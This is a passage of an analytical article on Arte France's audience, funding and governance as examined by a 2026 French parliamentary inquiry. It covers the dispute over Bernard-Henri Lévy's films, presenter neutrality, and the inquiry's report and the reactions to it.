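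Arte's streaming share is Patino's best evidence that the strategy has changed how people watch. He said that nearly 20% of Arte's audience came from streaming, the highest share of any French channel, against 14.9% for the pay channel Canal+ and 8.3% for TF1. Among 15- to 24-year-olds it was nearly half. But Arte's total audience is small, and if these percentages apply to the channels' overall shares of viewing, TF1's streaming audience is more than twice as large as Arte's. On the same measure, four-fifths of Arte's audience still came from ordinary television after nine years of platformisation.

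#### The average age

Charles Alloncle, the inquiry's rapporteur, praised Arte's documentaries but pointed out that the channel's average viewer was about 67.5 years old. Patino accepted the figure and said he did not expect this audience to get younger, but had aimed to add other groups to it. He put the average age at about 52 on the platform and 31 on social media, and the weighted average of all three at about 50, approaching the average for France.

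He did not state the weights. A simple average of the three ages is 50.2, so his result holds if the three groups count about equally. The platform's weight makes little difference because its average age is already close to 50, so the result depends mainly on whether the social media audience counts for as much as the channel's. If the channel counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, the average rises to 54.5. Without social media, and with Patino's own streaming share of 80% for the channel and 20% for the platform, it is over 64.

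Equal weights might be fair for counting people, since Arte has a great many followers, but they are much harder to defend for counting viewing time, because a 90-minute film then matters far more than a reel. Even 50 is not very close to the average age in France, which is about 43.

There is better evidence that Arte reaches young people at all. Patino said that 9.9 million people aged 15 to 34 had watched it in December 2025. He also cited an Ifop poll in which 92% of 15- to 24-year-olds agreed that Arte offered them good programmes. A month's reach can again include very brief viewing, and people can easily approve of a channel without watching it. But a channel whose typical viewer is in their late sixties would not normally reach so many people under 35, and Arte probably reaches most of them through its online programmes.

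### Money and the European expansion

Patino told the deputies that Arte France received 13 million euros less in 2025 than planned. The state's grant rose by 4.4 million euros that year, to 297.9 million, but in 2023 the government had suggested the increase might be larger. The grant stayed flat for 2026, which Patino acknowledged was an effort by the state in the circumstances. Arte France did better than France Télévisions, whose grant the government planned to cut by 65.3 million euros. But Arte France expected its costs to rise by 8.6 million euros, so a flat grant left it nearly 3% worse off.

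Under the equal-funding rule, if Arte France pays less into the GEIE, the German side has to pay less too, so the GEIE loses two euros for each one that France saves. Patino said that German funding had been rising and that the French side had stopped keeping up. The French contribution still rose in 2025, which means France had so far slowed the growth of the GEIE's budget without reducing it.

French programmes were mostly unaffected. Arte France invested 158 million euros directly in them in 2025, slightly more than it had budgeted. It had expected to draw on its reserves but instead added 1.4 million euros to them, partly because it saved on rent during a move to new offices. But it ordered fewer hours of new programmes, down from 1,045 to 1,008. Patino said 70 cents of every euro invested in Arte went into production. Arte France's direct investment comes to about 53 cents, so he was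 probably including programmes that the GEIE pays for.

The European expansion suffered more, because the extra money promised in 2023 was meant to pay for it. Arte wants to raise the number of programmes with subtitles in four languages from 1,800 to 5,000, and eventually to offer 24 languages. Vial found that rising prices were slowing both this work and Arte's plans for new technology. He thought that more use of AI could speed up the subtitling and help people find the programmes. Arte would also have to pay for marketing, since the new subtitles would do little good if viewers in other countries didn't know about them.

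## Disputes over Arte's governance and neutrality

Arte France gets most of its funding from public money, and the 2026 inquiry examined who controls how the company spends it. On 7 April Patino testified under oath, along with his editorial director, Boris Razon, and his head of strategy, Agnès Lanoë. They shared the hearing, which lasted nearly three hours, with three executives of the international channel TV5 Monde. According to the minutes of the Assemblée nationale, the rapporteur, Charles Alloncle, a deputy from the right-wing UDR group, complained mainly about the chairman of Arte France's supervisory board and about what Arte's presenters said outside the channel.

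### Bernard-Henri Lévy's films

Bernard-Henri Lévy, a philosopher and filmmaker, had chaired Arte's supervisory board for 31 years. Alloncle cited an October 2024 article in the French news site Off Investigation, which reported that Arte had changed its statutes in 2019 and 2024 so that Lévy could stay on past the age limit.

Alloncle accused Arte of putting 750,000 euros into Lévy's films between 2011 and 2022. He took the figure from a complaint that another deputy, Aymeric Caron, had sent to the Paris prosecutor. As examples he gave 250,000 euros for *Peshmerga* in 2016, 100,000 for *Pourquoi l'Ukraine* in 2022 and 68,700 for the rights to *Bosna!* in 2004. The *Bosna!* payment falls outside the period, so his examples account for only 350,000 euros of the total.

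The charge doesn't depend on Lévy having asked anyone for money, because his board appoints the head of Arte France, who is in charge of the people who select its programmes. An employee who receives a proposal for a film by the chairman knows this. Alloncle also doubted that the board was really overseeing Patino, and twice asked for an example of it criticising one of his decisions. Patino said the board had sometimes asked him to explain or develop a decision, but he would give examples only in writing.

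Patino replied that only the 2022 film dated from his presidency. He said that Arte had paid the productions, not Lévy, who as far as he knew had asked not to be paid for that film. He added that Lévy had no editorial power and sat on none of the committees that choose programmes. Patino also argued that only the shareholders and the supervisory board itself can set conflict-of-interest rules for that board, not the management board it oversees. He said that neither the state's representatives on the supervisory board nor Arte's lawyers had raised the matter with him.

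He added that Arte had produced none of Lévy's later films about Ukraine. France Télévisions did support one of them, *Slava Ukraini*. In *Financement public apporté à Bernard-Henri Levy*, a written question to the culture minister, Ballard complained that the company had contributed 300,000 euros, nearly 40% of the budget, and that this was the seventh film linked to Lévy that it had backed. This helps Patino a little, because it suggests that Lévy could get public money for his films from a broadcaster whose board he did not chair. But the comparison isn't fully independent, because France Télévisions is Arte France's largest shareholder.

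#### How Arte approved the 2022 film

Patino and Razon said the film went through Arte's usual stages. Arte France's society and culture unit, which handles geopolitics and investigations, decided to support it. Razon said that Lévy had exclusive footage and access in Ukraine, and that Arte had few documentaries on the subject just after the Russian invasion. Razon and three colleagues then approved the project in the internal committee. The commissioning editors and the programme departments of Arte GEIE and the German side approved it at the joint programme conference.

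Documentaries made for the cinema need an additional approval at the start, from a committee of independent members that meets four times a year at Arte's film subsidiary.

The best argument in Arte's defense is that German editors voted on the film and could have stopped it, and Lévy's board has no say over their careers. But they only see projects that the French side has already chosen, and the French staff work for managers whom Lévy's board appoints.

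Patino's reply is less complete for 2016. He had been editorial director of Arte France since 2015, a post that includes chairing the internal committee. *Peshmerga*, the most expensive film Alloncle named, came out in 2016. His committee probably considered it, unless Arte had approved it before he arrived. Nobody at the hearing asked him about this.

Left-wing and centrist deputies protested that Alloncle was mixing up Lévy's films with Patino's appointment. After a ten-minute suspension, Alloncle accepted that Patino had no part in awarding the contracts. He was right about the films from before 2015, when Patino was not yet at Arte, but he may have conceded too much about *Peshmerga*.

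#### The criminal investigation

Paris prosecutors opened an investigation into suspected *prise illégale d'intérêts*, the French offence of taking an unlawful interest. Alloncle said that the news agency AFP had reported this on 13 February 2025, and complained that Lévy was already under investigation when the board reappointed Patino that December. On 7 April 2026, Jérémie Patrier-Leitus, the inquiry's chair, said that the investigation was still going on, and Patino said that Arte had answered all the prosecutors' questions. The case's progress since then is unclear. According to Alloncle, Lévy responded by speaking of a "campaign of harassment".

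The offence concerns people entrusted with a public service who take an interest in a transaction they are responsible for supervising, administering or paying for. Lévy's lack of editorial power may not be enough to clear him, because supervision also counts. When Patrier-Leitus began to read out the article of the criminal code, Patino objected that it did not apply to Lévy and said that he himself was the head of the public company. A court might disagree, since Lévy chairs the company's supervisory board.

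The supervisory board's minutes would do much to settle the dispute. French company law normally requires such a board to authorise in advance any contract in which a member has an interest, without that member's vote. Patino believed that someone had mentioned each film to the board under this procedure, and said that the 2022 one had raised no questions, but a mention does not establish that the board authorised the contract. If the minutes show that the board authorised each contract beforehand without Lévy, and the producers' accounts show that he earned nothing, little remains of Alloncle's charge except that the contracts look bad. If the board only heard about the contracts afterwards, or Lévy made money from them, the charge is serious.

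Arte has tightened its rules for staff. Patino said almost everyone in the programme units now has to declare their interests, and that management board members also file declarations with the state's transparency authority. He was right that he could not impose such rules on the supervisory board, but he didn't need to, because Arte France could refuse to finance films by that board's members. Arte would have lost very few documentaries, and both Patino and Lévy would have been spared the suspicion.

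### Neutrality without Arcom

Arcom can order French broadcasters to respect pluralism and can fine those that don't, but the founding treaty exempted Arte from its control. Patino said that Arte's statutes also reflect *Staatsferne*, the German principle that public broadcasters should keep their distance from the state.

He listed several checks that take Arcom's place. French and German audit courts examine Arte's accounts, and at the programme conference editors from the two countries have to justify their choices to each other. The GEIE's general assembly can check speaking time, pluralism and impartiality. An advisory committee representing civil society meets three times a year, watches programmes and publishes its opinion of them. Arte has also set up a scientific committee to advise on science programmes. During election campaigns, Arte voluntarily follows Arcom's rules.

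These checks are weaker than oversight by a regulator. Audit courts mainly examine finances. The assembly is part of Arte, and two of its French representatives are state officials, which is at odds with keeping the state at a distance. The advisory committee is more independent, but it can only advise. French and German editors may well correct each other's national blind spots, but they are less likely to notice assumptions they share.

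#### Jean Massiet and "Euroguessr"

Jean Massiet became known for "Backseat", a political programme on the streaming site Twitch. He presents "Euroguessr", a game in which people use clues to work out where in Europe a video was filmed. Arte hired the company that produces "Backseat" to make the game.

In 2023 Massiet defended his refusal to invite the far-right Rassemblement national onto his own channel. In February 2026 he said on the channel that people who vote for the far right are "connards" (roughly, "assholes"). Alloncle thought that public television should not employ someone who insulted millions of voters, on air or not. Patrier-Leitus made a better argument, based on how Arte had hired and presented Massiet. Arte had chosen him for his following, knowing his politics, and mentioned "Backseat" when introducing him on its website. In Patrier-Leitus's view, Arte could not say that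 what Massiet did elsewhere had nothing to do with it.

Razon answered that Massiet was responsible for what he said on his own channel, and that Arte's agreement with the producer required "Euroguessr" to be neutral. He did not defend the insult, which Patino said Arte would have found totally unacceptable on its own screens. Their case is good, because a broadcaster that had to answer for everything its presenters said elsewhere could hardly hire anyone with known opinions. Razon weakened it by saying that the matter could have been discussed if the programme had failed, because a large audience is a good reason to make a programme about Europe but has no bearing on whether its presenter is impartial.

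When Alloncle asked whether anyone had reprimanded Massiet, Patino said that Arte could reprimand him only under his contract, which covered his work for Arte. That may be true of this contract, but Arte could have written a different one. The ethics clause in France Télévisions' (2026) contracts for magazine and game shows lets the broadcaster suspend a host, even one it does not employ, for public statements that are manifestly contrary to public order or decency and seriously harm its reputation.

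The wording of Massiet's contract would show what Arte could have done, but judging whether "Euroguessr" is biased requires watching the episodes. Patino asked the chair, Patrier-Leitus, whether he had seen anything slanted in them. Patrier-Leitus replied that this was not the question, and nobody else gave an example either.

#### "28 minutes" and a rejected documentary

Alloncle also brought up a 2016 magazine interview in which Élisabeth Quin, who presents "28 minutes", said the programme would not invite Marine Le Pen, then the leader of the far right. Patino said he had never heard of the remark. Razon explained that Arte's studio programmes do not invite any national politicians, which treats all the parties alike. But a programme can still lean one way in its choice of journalists and academics, and an outside review of a year's guests would be better evidence of whether it does than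 the 2016 interview.

Alloncle's most relevant example was a German documentary about antisemitism that Arte refused to show in 2017, although the joint programme conference had approved the project in April 2015. One of the film's directors told Le Monde that Arte France had always been reluctant. Arte eventually broadcast the film. Patino said that he was not familiar with the story, and that one side of Arte often turns down the other's proposals. This doesn't explain why Arte rejected a film it had already approved. Arte said at the time that the finished film differed from the project it had agreed to, which can be a fair reason.

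Alloncle told Patino that he had not been in post in 2017. Patino was not yet president then, but he was Arte France's editorial director. Surprisingly, he did not remember a dispute that the national press had covered, and his account of it would have been useful.

### The inquiry's report

The committee adopted Alloncle's report in a closed-door vote on 27 April 2026, and the Assembly published it on 5 May. According to Blocman (2026), in *Committee of inquiry proposes stricter duty of discretion for presenters and producers*, it contains 70 recommendations, to which Patrier-Leitus added 40 counter-proposals. Many are about France Télévisions, including one to merge its channels France 2 and France 5.

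At least six of the recommendations apply to public broadcasters in general, and so in principle to Arte France, which the Assemblée nationale had included in the inquiry's scope. Alloncle wants a duty of neutrality that extends to employees' social media, a published scale of penalties and a stricter duty of restraint for presenters. The stricter duty seems aimed at cases like Massiet's, though he works for an outside producer. Broadcasters would consult Arcom when drawing up their codes of conduct, which would involve a regulator that the treaty left out of Arte's affairs.

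Other recommendations would make ethics committees more independent of company management and change how senior managers are appointed. Either the ministry would confirm them, or the board would interview three finalists and publish the minutes. Published minutes would be useful at Arte, since Patino did not tell the deputies whether he had any rivals in 2025. Alloncle also wants the President of the Republic to appoint the heads of public broadcasters. If this included Arte France, it would be hard to reconcile with *Staatsferne*, the German principle that broadcasters should be independent of the state.

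SNJ-CGT (2026), a journalists' union, found this last idea hypocritical, because Alloncle had treated earlier work in ministers' offices as a sign of political collusion. It also argued that broadcasters could enforce neutrality off air only by putting their staff under general surveillance. This is a strong objection to a rule for thousands of employees, but it is less convincing for well-known presenters, since anyone could watch Massiet's remarks on Twitch.

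CGT's *Rapport Alloncle* (2026) went further and described the Alloncle report as an attack steered by the far right and the media owner Vincent Bolloré. Another union, the SNJ, had already complained about the hearings in *L’audiovisuel public vaut mieux que cette commission d'enquête* (2026), which accused the committee of putting on a show with famous presenters and missing the real issues.

Deputies were divided too. At the closed meeting, Patrier-Leitus said he could accept publishing proposals he disagreed with, but not the draft's insinuations and accusations, which he found intolerable, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 64* (2026). The socialist Ayda Hadizadeh indicated she would vote against it. The centrist Erwan Balanant complained that Alloncle had taken up 20% of the speaking time, while other members had two minutes per hearing. But in *Audiovisuel public*,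 a written question to the culture minister, Taché welcomed the report as evidence of a deep crisis in public broadcasting.

On 12 May Alloncle tabled a bill on conflicts of interest. It takes up only one of his recommendations, that the transparency authority should vet public broadcasting executives before they move to private companies. The president of France Télévisions and Patrier-Leitus had both suggested this, according to the Assemblée nationale's report on the bill. It is unclear whether the bill has become law. The bill deals with executives who leave for production companies, so it would not stop a channel from financing films by the chairman of its own supervisory board.
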